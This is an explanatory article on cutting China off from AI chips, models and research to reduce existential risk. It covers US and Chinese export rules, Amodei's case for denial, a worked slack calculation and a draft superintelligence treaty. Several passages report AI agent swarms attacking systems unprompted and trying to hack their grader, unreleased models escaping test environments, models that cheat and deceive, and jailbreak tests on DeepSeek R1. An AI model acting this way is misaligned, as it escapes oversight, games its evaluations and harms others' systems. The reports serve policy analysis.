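# Cutting off a rival state from AI technology and research to reduce existential risk: the arguments and the feasibility

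## What a cut-off would cover and what is already restricted

An AI technology cut-off is a policy by which one state withholds from a rival the specialised chips, chipmaking machines, trained models, research and skilled people needed to build advanced AI. States have long withheld technology from rivals for military and commercial reasons. The newer proposal is to do so to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Nearly all of the discussion concerns the United States withholding technology from China. Export controls are the most modest form of cut-off. These laws require a government licence before listed goods, software or know-how go to certain countries or users, and the United States already has many of them. Decoupling is the most sweeping form and would cut most or all technological ties between the two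 countries.

The worry about catastrophe has two main parts. One is loss of control. Developers shape a modern AI model's behaviour by training it on large amounts of data and rewarding the results they want, but they cannot yet reliably check what aims, if any, the training has produced. If a model became better than people at planning, hacking and research, and its aims differed from those of its makers, it might resist correction, and people might be unable to regain control. The other part is misuse, above all for weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the US Commerce Department's export-control office, cited assessments that AI could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and could support powerful cyberattacks. Experts disagree widely about how likely either kind of catastrophe is.

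For people who hold these fears, one remedy is pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. But a country that slows alone may just lose the lead to a rival that does not. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research firm's note of December 2026 on US technology controls, links this problem to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next, stronger AI with less and less human involvement. Anthropic, an AI developer, and many supporters of strict controls hold that if this process is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept them only if China slows down at the same time. Others, including Jensen Huang, who led the chip designer Nvidia until November 2026, regard recursive self-improvement as one more step in the normal course of AI development.

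### The channels

AI capability crosses borders in at least seven ways, and US law treats them very unevenly. In early December 2026 the position towards China was roughly this:

- Advanced AI chips need a licence, and for most of them the government presumes that it will refuse. One class, that of Nvidia's H200, gets a more open review.
- The machines that make advanced chips also need a licence, as do the software and know-how that go with them.
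- Remote access means renting computing power in a data centre abroad, so that no chip crosses the renter's border. It was largely open until 19 November 2026, when a new rule began to require licences for chips in data centres that provide large amounts of it to Chinese companies.
- Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. No export control written specifically for them is in force, and anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A rival can also learn from a model's outputs, by training its own model on them.
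- Published research is generally outside export control altogether.
- People carry know-how with them. The law can treat a conversation with a foreign engineer as an export, though the main chip rules exempt such releases. Americans need a licence to help advanced chip plants in China.
- Investment brings money and often expertise. Since January 2025 the Treasury Department has barred some American investments in Chinese companies that work on AI, advanced chips or quantum computing, and has required notice of others.

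A full cut-off would close all seven, and Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in January 2025 to close most of them at once.

### How export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security runs most American export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its basic tool is a list of items that may need a licence, depending on the destination. When an exporter applies for a licence, officials judge the application by a published standard. They expect to refuse under a "presumption of denial", but start with no such expectation under "case-by-case review". A restricted item is therefore not necessarily banned, and the government can loosen a control considerably by changing the standard without changing the list.

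The list classifies AI chips by performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security puts a chip in the top category if its "total processing performance" reaches 4,800. This score is roughly the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H200 scores close to 16,000. A chip that scores only 1,600 also falls in the category if it has enough performance per square millimetre, which makes it harder for a buyer to get round the limit with many small chips.

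End-use rules cover ordinary goods that serve a dangerous purpose, which a control list misses. Under these rules, an exporter who knows that an item will go to a specified use needs a licence even if the item would not otherwise require one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) set such rules for supercomputers and advanced chip plants in China. A plant counts as advanced if it makes, for example, processors with modern three-dimensional transistors at the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or finer, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. Reed Smith, a law firm, reported in *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the Bureau had also reminded exporters of its catch-all controls in connection with chips used to train AI models.

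End-use rules depend on what the exporter knows, and the Bureau acknowledged in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that this is a problem in China. Under its strategy of "military-civil fusion", China aims to remove the barriers between civilian and military research and industry, so a seller often cannot tell which customer an item will end up serving. The Bureau therefore required Americans to get a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even when they cannot determine the precise end use. It also keeps an Entity List of organisations to which exports need a licence, and in 2022 it widened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on it.

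Many of these chips never enter the United States, since foundries in Taiwan make most of them. The foreign direct product rule extends US law to goods made abroad with certain US technology, software or tools. For example, under the 2022 text, a Chinese company that uses American software to design an advanced AI chip in China may need an American licence to send the design to a foundry in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the rule's reach over foreign-made goods again.

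US export controls also cover know-how shared inside the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) explain that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Such a release, called a "deemed export", generally needs a licence if sending the same technology to that country would need one. Naturalised US citizens and US permanent residents are exempt, according to the bureau's *Deemed exports* page.

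On paper this is a strong power over the movement of expertise, but the Bureau of Industry and Security has mostly declined to use it in the chip rules. The licence requirements it created for advanced chips in October 2022 do not apply to deemed exports, and it wrote the same exclusion into its controls on chipmaking machines and related technology. A flowchart from the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2024) shows at least one exception. Know-how for gate-all-around transistors, the newest design, needs a licence when the recipient is a Chinese national hired after 6 September 2024. Those hired by that date may continue to receive it, subject to reporting.

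Export controls don't cover research meant for open publication. The Bureau's regulation on *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* exempts research if people in the field ordinarily publish the results and share them broadly, and the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The exemption still holds if a sponsor checks a draft for its own secrets or for patent rights. Export controls can apply once a researcher or company decides to keep a result private, so a training method that a university could publish freely may be restricted if an AI company keeps it as a trade secret.

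The fundamental research exclusion covers only the results of research. A controlled chip or proprietary technology used in a project still needs any licence it would otherwise require. The Bureau of Industry and Security advises that even a collaboration with a partner on the Entity List, which names organisations the government distrusts, needs no licence so long as it stays within fundamental research.

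### The rules since October 2022

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes a long-term expansion of controls that has come in fits and starts. The main steps, with their current status, are these:

- On 7 October 2022 the Bureau announced licence requirements for advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking machines bound for China. These rules, much amended, remain the core of the system.
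- In October 2023 it changed the technical thresholds, added more destinations, and required licences worldwide for sales to companies with headquarters in China. That last requirement still stands. When exporters asked whether it had lapsed, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) answered in guidance of 31 May that it had not.
- In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need in quantity, along with more chipmaking machines and design software. 
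- In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 it formally removed most of it.
- On 8 December 2025 President Trump said that he would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip, in exchange, as the law firm Pillsbury reported, for a 25% fee to the US government. A rule of 15 January 2026 put the policy into effect, and it was still in place in December 2026.
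- On 19 November 2026 the remote-access rule took effect. The Bureau is taking comments on it until 19 January 2027.

The Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious attempt so far to control where frontier AI (the most capable models) could exist. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere, then sorted countries into three groups. Companies from the United States and 18 allies could generally get chips in those countries without a licence if they certified that they met certain conditions. China and other countries under a US arms embargo stayed under their existing strict rules. Every other country received an allowance of chips for 2025 to 2027, and companies there could obtain more by meeting security standards.

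The rule also created the first American export control on model weights. It covered only certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, and did not restrict open-weight models. It added no restriction on using even the most advanced models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's machines. Kharon, a risk-data company, quoted the official complaint of May 2025 that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The weight control is now gone, but Morrison Foerster noted that the November 2026 text keeps other parts of the rule, including the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing.

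The H200 policy permits sales to China only within limits. The H200 was Nvidia's second-best AI chip in December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The rule in the Federal Register (2026) moved applications for chips up to roughly that level from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but only if the seller meets several conditions. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American users. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the seller must certify that the exports will not delay American orders. A Chinese company can get case-by-case review for chips shipped from the United States to a site in China, but it still faces a presumption of denial for chips going to its data centre in, say, Malaysia.

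### China's own controls

China also restricts exports of its technology and has moved to extend those restrictions to AI. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of their catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. The state newspaper Global Times, in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), counted 40 additions, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. The draft would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26, which companies could still export with permission.

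The AI prohibitions described there include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or key information infrastructure. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying models overseas if they contain restricted technology, but not access to models through websites, apps or APIs. It would also exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The abandoned American Diffusion Rule left similar gaps for open weights and API access.

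The ministries took comments until 15 November, with a final version to follow. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics, cited in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), said that the proposed requirement to register exports would apply immediately, even to exports already under way, and that a control is usually not a ban. The commerce ministry presented the revision as routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. The revision came during a fragile trade truce with the United States, so outside observers may reasonably doubt that this explanation is complete.

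### Three aims

People defend these restrictions for at least three purposes, and conflating them causes much confusion. The first is economic advantage, which means keeping revenue, market share and industrial leadership at home. The second is military advantage, or keeping a rival's armed forces and intelligence services behind one's own. The third is lower existential risk. Success is hardest to define for this third purpose, because it depends on the chance that anyone, including the country imposing the restrictions, loses control of an AI system or enables a catastrophe with one.

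The aims can call for different rules. A government worried about weapons design may want to stop even small shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave this reason for its controls of 2022 to 2024, saying that military and intelligence services could use even a few advanced chips. Someone worried about uncontrollable frontier models cares much more about the very large clusters of chips needed to train them. A government that wants revenue would rather sell the chips, or at least the second-best ones.

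The official reasons for the American rules have been mostly military. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security cited concerns about advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and about faster and more accurate military decisions. It also cited human rights abuses, particularly surveillance, a concern that does not fit neatly under any of the three aims. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) again gave military modernisation and surveillance as the reasons.

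The Bureau justified the H200 rule of January 2026 differently, writing in the Federal Register that the change was necessary to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". The rule's conditions also protect the supply of chips to American customers. Those conditions and the 25% fee bring the policy closer to the economic aim than any earlier rule, though officials would not separate economic and security aims so sharply. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Bureau acts, also links them by treating leadership in science, engineering and manufacturing as a requirement of national security.

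The Bureau said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the remote-access rule was meant to stop customers from getting round limits on physical shipments by renting the same chips in third countries. The announcement uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", but it does not mention losing control of such systems. China also gave security reasons for its restrictions. In *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, Chan (2026) reported official concern about the "misuse and abuse" of technology.

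Only the Diffusion Rule's stated reasons came close to the third aim, using denial to gain time for safety. Most of the argument for the rule, which the US government never enforced, was about weapons, cyberattacks and American leadership. But the Bureau of Industry and Security also listed benefits of a staged spread of AI, including time to understand the risks of each generation of models and to develop "safety mitigations" before the most advanced weights and the largest clusters spread around the world.

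## Denying a rival AI technology to gain time for safety

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the most prominent advocate of denial as a way to gain time. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he proposed keeping chips and chipmaking machines from autocracies for a few years. Democracies could use that buffer to build powerful AI more carefully while staying comfortably ahead. Amodei saw no other realistic way to slow down. If every company in the democracies stopped, he wrote, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody has a way to make them stop.

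Amodei and his company have made the argument in pieces, over several essays. Put together, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. AI may soon be dangerous and decisive. Besides the risks of lost control and misuse, a government with far better AI than anyone else might be able to dominate other countries.
2. Making AI safe takes time, and capability is growing faster than researchers' knowledge of how to do it.
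3. A leader can slow down only by as much as it leads. If it slows by more, the rival arrives first.
4. A rival close behind takes away that room. It would also take less care than the leader if it got there first.
5. Compute, the computing power on which developers train and run models, is the input that a government can most easily withhold.
6. The leader should therefore withhold compute from the rival and use the time it gains on safety.

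The third premise is why Amodei does not simply ask American companies to stop, and the fourth is why he thinks it matters who arrives first. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical essay, quotes Amodei's warning that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Alignment means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend. Amodei added that even if those projects avoided the risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

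Without the fourth premise, either side could use the argument. A Chinese official could accept the first three premises and conclude that China should hold America back. Some people in China do see America as the source of the danger. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translated a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Liu felt forced to join a "cruel arms race" and especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

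On the fifth premise, Tarun Chhabra (2025) of Anthropic told the US Senate that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Washington can do little about China's skilled researchers, cheap energy and plentiful data, but China can't yet make enough advanced chips. A shortage should also slow the search for more efficient methods because, as Anthropic points out, finding them takes many experiments, which also need chips. This responds to the common objection that scarcity will push Chinese developers to find such methods.

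### How the argument took shape

In January 2025 DeepSeek came close to the performance of American models at a lower cost, and people began to ask whether export controls still made sense. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, that many of them had missed a long-running fall in costs. Amodei (2025) argued in a first essay on the subject, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models, at least for a while. Since AI can help to build better AI, they might turn that temporary lead into a lasting one. 404 Media took the headline *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* from the essay, but the danger Amodei stressed was Chinese dominance rather than human extinction.

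Three months later, *The urgency of interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) linked export controls to safety. It proposed using them to create a "security buffer", giving researchers time to learn how to see what is going on inside a model, much as an MRI scan shows the inside of a body.

In a May 2026 policy paper, *2028* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the United States and its allies might secure a lead over China of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they acted at once. It estimated the existing lead at several months or more, as did Kyle Chan in written testimony to a House committee in April. It said Chinese developers had stayed this close through talent, gaps in the export rules and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic asked for stricter rules and more enforcement against chip smuggling, the use of foreign data centres and sales of chipmaking equipment.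 It also wanted action against distillation and government help in selling American AI abroad.

*2028* says little about slowing down. In its favourable scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, and China does not match that year's best American models until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use this "breathing room" to set rules and norms for AI. But slowing down for safety would shrink the lead, since each month of delay brings the rival a month closer. Those who want the lead for military or commercial reasons will be reluctant to use it up, and *2028* does not say how much of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic would give up.

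By September, Amodei was openly asking for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because recursive self-improvement was beginning. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet.

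He said he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023, when others called for a pause, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models cheat and deceive, so researchers have something to study, and he believed that "an extra year or two" of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

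Amodei's plan had three steps: independent evaluators inside AI companies, common limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that, alongside these steps, he asked Washington to sell China no powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. He expected these measures to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years, according to *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily, 2026). China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony". Washington has since restricted remote access, but it still considers applications to sell China the H200 chip.

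Amodei (2026) kept this position in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He proposed laws, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and wanted the United States to work with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

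### A worked example

By slowing a rival, denial could give the leader more time to delay without falling behind. Suppose, for illustration, that the rival is 18 months from a dangerous capability and the leader is 12 months away. Even without denial, the leader can delay by 6 months and still reach the capability at the same time as the rival.

If denial cuts the rival's speed to 60%, the rival needs 18 ÷ 0.6 = 30 months. The leader still needs 12, so its slack, the longest it can delay and still finish no later than the rival, grows from 6 months to 18. In general, the slack is *R*/*s* − *L*, where *R* is the number of months the rival needs at full speed, *L* is the number the leader needs, and *s* is the fraction of its speed the rival keeps under denial.

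The rival may recover some of its lost speed by smuggling chips, renting them abroad or distilling the leader's models. The table starts from the same numbers and varies how much of the intended 40% slowdown is lost to this leakage.

| Share of the slowdown lost to leakage | Rival's speed | Rival's time to the capability | Leader's slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30 months | 18 months |
| A quarter | 70% | 25.7 months | 13.7 months |
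| Half | 80% | 22.5 months | 10.5 months |
| Three quarters | 90% | 20 months | 8 months |
| All | 100% | 18 months | 6 months |

Denying a rival AI technology adds 12 months of slack if the full slowdown holds, but only 4.5 if leaks undo half of it. The first leaks do the most damage because the time the rival needs is inversely proportional to its speed of progress. Losing the first quarter of the slowdown takes 4.3 months from the leader, while losing the last quarter takes only 2.

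The gain also depends on how long denial lasts. Denial adds slack equal to the number of months it holds multiplied by the share of the rival's speed it removes, which here is 30 × 0.4 = 12 months. At that strength, gaining one extra year takes two and a half years of denial, and gaining two takes five. Amodei doubts that denial can work for more than a few years, because China will eventually build its own chips. On these numbers, the "extra year or two" he hopes for looks possible only with a severe slowdown and few leaks. A late start also reduces the slack. If the rival has enough chips in stock to keep going at full speed for the first 6 months, the leader has 14 months of slack instead of 18.

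All of this depends on how much a chip shortage slows a developer, and the 60% is only an assumption. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of about one to two years.

Amodei would not be satisfied with a tie, because he wants democracies to win comfortably. If the leader insists on finishing 6 months ahead, it can slow down by 12 months with denial but not at all without it. This probably makes denial more attractive to anyone who fears a Chinese victory.

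The example also assumes that the two countries progress independently, but the follower learns from the leader. *America First* suggests that if American companies slowed down together, open models elsewhere would probably slow as well, though it calls this speculation. Anthropic's account of distillation supports the same conclusion. If Chinese developers depend heavily on American models, the United States already has more time to spare than the arithmetic implies, even without new restrictions. Theft reduces that time, because a rival that steals a finished model catches up immediately, however slow its own research is.

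An American lead makes a delay for safety possible but does not guarantee one. American companies also compete with one another, so any company that used the 18 months for safety could lose its customers to one that did not. The second step of Amodei's plan is therefore a common legal framework for all of them. Denying the rival technology without such a framework might lengthen the American lead without making anyone more careful.

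### Whether Chinese developers take less care

Anthropic offers three main pieces of evidence for this part of the fourth premise. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common jailbreaking technique (a way of getting round a model's refusals). The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. An independent assessment from April 2026 found that Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed to refuse requests related to CBRN weapons far more often than American frontier models did.

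This is fairly good evidence about misuse. The difference between 94% and 8% is very large, and the Kimi result suggests that the problem was not confined to one company or one year. Chinese developers also often release their models' weights, which lets anyone remove whatever safeguards exist. However, Anthropic notes that these developers seem to be starting to keep their best models private.

Whether a model refuses dangerous requests is much weaker evidence about loss of control. A model might deceive its developers even if it refuses to help a would-be terrorist, and willingness to help with anything doesn't imply that a model has aims of its own. The risk of losing control depends more on whether a company looks for deception, keeps its agents contained, and stops when something goes wrong. The count of published evaluations is more relevant here, but it measures only what companies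 disclose, and a company may test a model without telling anyone. The count is also more than a year old. Anthropic itself says that a growing number of researchers at Chinese companies worry about safety, though it thinks that safety practice there still falls short of American practice.

American companies also had alarming failures in 2026. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes several incidents in which unreleased models broke out of their test environments inside frontier AI companies, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. Amodei wrote that incidents like the one at OpenAI, though less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. These incidents are hard to reconcile with the claim that US companies are "carefully preventing" these risks, though they don't show that Chinese developers are any more careful. American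 companies have stronger models, so they would encounter such problems first, and they may also report them more readily.

The premise is a prediction about what a Chinese developer would do with a much more dangerous model than any it has now. Developers' present habits are only a rough guide, partly because some may come from being behind. Anthropic argues that a close race pushes companies in both countries to release models without proper testing. If that is right, a Chinese company short of chips may well use fewer of them for safety tests, and denial could make it more careless. The carelessness would matter less if denial also kept the company's models well short of the dangerous level.

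### Fear of AI and trust in AI

Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but when he discusses China, he assumes the same systems will obey whichever government owns them. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

In his November essay, Amodei replies that the danger of AI depends on how carefully people build it, and is not a fixed chance of disaster. On this view, AI built in a hurry may well be uncontrollable, while AI built with an extra year or two of safety work can probably be controlled. One can therefore consistently fear rushed AI and hope to control AI built more carefully. He also warns that Chinese projects might either lose control of their AI or keep control and use it for conquest.

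This seems to remove the contradiction, but it is still a large bet that denial will gain enough time. If researchers need ten years to make powerful AI safe and denial gives them two, the leader reaches the same danger a little later. Amodei accepts that his position depends on safe AI being possible, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Someone who already believes safe AI is impossible has little reason to want an American lead, and will probably prefer a halt that binds both countries.

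A country that controlled AI would not necessarily use it well. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranked the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest threat of AI-enabled tyranny, but put democracies with advanced AI second and AI companies further down the list. He wanted firm limits on what democratic governments may do with AI, including a complete ban on domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. So his case for denial depends on such limits holding in the country that wins.

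### Anthropic's interest in the outcome

Anthropic would gain commercially from much of what it asks for. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but calls his plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", a company then ahead in the AI race and preparing to go public. In the Global Times article that People's Daily carried, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that cheap, fast-improving Chinese open models threaten Anthropic's business. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said in the same article that once people believe AI will settle the fate of nations, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" and its valuation rises.

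Amodei answered an earlier form of this charge in September 2025. Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that Anthropic was not trying to manipulate the chip market, because it favoured the same restriction at every layer of the technology. That month Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by firms based in China, which presumably cost it some sales. Other parties also have interests; Nvidia, for example, earns money from the chip sales that Anthropic wants to stop.

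A motive is a reason to ask which of an argument's premises outsiders can check, though it does not make the argument wrong. Outsiders can test Chinese models, as the US government did with DeepSeek's, and estimate chip production. It is much harder for them to check how far Chinese developers depend on distillation, or how close American companies' unreleased models are to dangerous capabilities. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, raises a further problem in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026). Many of the people best able to criticise Anthropic's views on China, he writes, now work for the company or hope to.

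Karpf also doubts the independent evaluators, who would have to confirm that a company was using its slack for safety. He expects that evaluators who sit among Anthropic's staff and do similar work for a fraction of the pay will end up applying for jobs there. He thinks the industry will capture its monitors unless there is a regulator with the power to fine companies.

More worryingly, governments may accept the part of the argument about China and ignore the part about slowing down. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies have used the race with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. In an essay against safety regulation, for example, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. Amodei values a lead over China because it would allow time for caution, whereas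 Andreessen treats the fear of losing that lead as a reason to avoid safety rules.

### What counts as a lead

Bauschard also complains that Amodei never defines a lead in AI. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other uses AI in more factories, and an advantage might vanish with the next release. He argues that a lead matters only when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example when one country can attack computer systems that the other cannot defend.

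*2028* defines a lead in AI more clearly than Amodei's essays do. Anthropic separates the quality of a country's models from how widely its economy and government use them, how far they spread abroad, and how well the country copes with the disruption. It considers model quality the most important, but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster. For the safety argument, it is enough to define the lead as the time between the leader reaching a particular dangerous capability and the rival reaching it, as in the worked example. Nobody can measure that time in advance, and differences in test scores are only a rough guide to it.

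Ding also objects to the timetable. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and *2028* moved the date of transformative AI to 2028. Ding's research suggests that technologies as general as electricity take decades to change economies and armies, whereas Anthropic describes new military capabilities being fielded within weeks. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the drawbacks of denial matter more, especially the risk of hastening an independent Chinese chip industry.

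A reader commented under Ding's article that Ding had not taken seriously the prospect of AI rapidly improving itself. The acceleration that Amodei described in September supports the reader's point about capability, but it doesn't show how quickly an army can absorb new tools. Ding's objection is much stronger against the fear of Chinese military dominance than against the fear of losing control of AI. A country has to build AI into its weapons and train people to use them before it can dominate others, whereas the agents in the OpenAI incident started attacking other systems without anyone having to adopt them first.

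## Cut-offs as part of a treaty that binds both sides

Some people who want to restrict AI chips want to hold everyone, including the United States, below a common limit rather than help one country win. They would do this by controlling chips and chipmaking machines. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is a paper on the race to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It presents Washington's defining choice as whether to seek an advantage through an American-led project or set up a control regime that includes China. The paper adds that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to build superintelligence.

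Whether a government wants to win the AI race or call it off, it needs ways to confirm that a rival is not building certain AI systems. *Contain and Verify*, an essay by a former researcher on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, points out that arriving first does not end the competition. If China later built an AI that could disrupt American nuclear command even a small percentage of the time, having an American system that could disrupt China's more reliably would be little comfort. The United States would have to stop China from ever reaching certain capabilities and be confident that China had given up trying. Few people have studied how to confirm that another country is not building something.

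### A draft treaty against superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley (2025), gives the full text of a proposed treaty with commentary. They want a halt until alignment is solved, which could take decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They conclude that the limits have to cover the whole world, and their treaty would deny AI technology to countries that refuse to join.

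The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body beneath it. The draft measures training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the total amount of arithmetic that goes into a model. It measures hardware against the H100, an Nvidia chip with about the same processing score as the H200. Its main thresholds are these:

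| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report of all code and data, approved methods only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No restriction |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent | Registration and inspection in a declared facility |

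These limits are severe. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the maximum of 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody can predict what a given amount of training will produce, and because better methods will make models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP more capable over time. People could keep using the 50 to 100 models that were above the limit by mid-2025, but nobody could train them much further.

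The hardware limit is fairly well matched to the training limits. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident. Running at full capacity in realistic conditions, they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. Someone with an unregistered but legal cluster could train small models freely but would find it impractical to train a forbidden one.

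Governments would have 120 days to find and register everything above the legal limit. A data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and intelligence services can probably locate one with 10,000. The authors are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The legal limit is therefore far below what foreign intelligence services can reliably detect, so the agreement would depend on each government searching its own territory honestly. Sales records, whistleblowers and foreign inspectors would provide a check on those searches.

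Inspectors would then monitor the registered chips using cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work. Restricting the chips to slow cables would help, because training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. If the inspectors still could not tell what a facility was doing, its owner would have to switch the chips off.

Members could buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval. Non-members would face a presumption of denial, the standard the United States now applies to most advanced chips bound for China. The draft goes further than the American rules by also requiring members to get authorisation before selling outsiders ordinary, non-AI chips of the 28-nanometre generation or finer. The draft also raises the possibility of barring outsiders from renting chips and using models through APIs. If a country still pursued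 superintelligence, the coalition would try sanctions and visa bans, and if those failed it would disrupt the work by other means.

Any country can escape this cut-off by joining and accepting inspectors. An American ally that refused to join would lose its supply, while China, as a member, would keep buying. Chipmaking machines are an exception. Even a member would need the agreement of the whole Executive Council to import them, because a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

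Possible conditions for lifting the limits include an alignment field with a years-long record of solving its problems, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. These conditions are demanding and rather vague, and either of the two leading governments could block a decision that they had been met. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also accept that the political will for it does not exist, so they propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency measures.

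### Checking a ban on research

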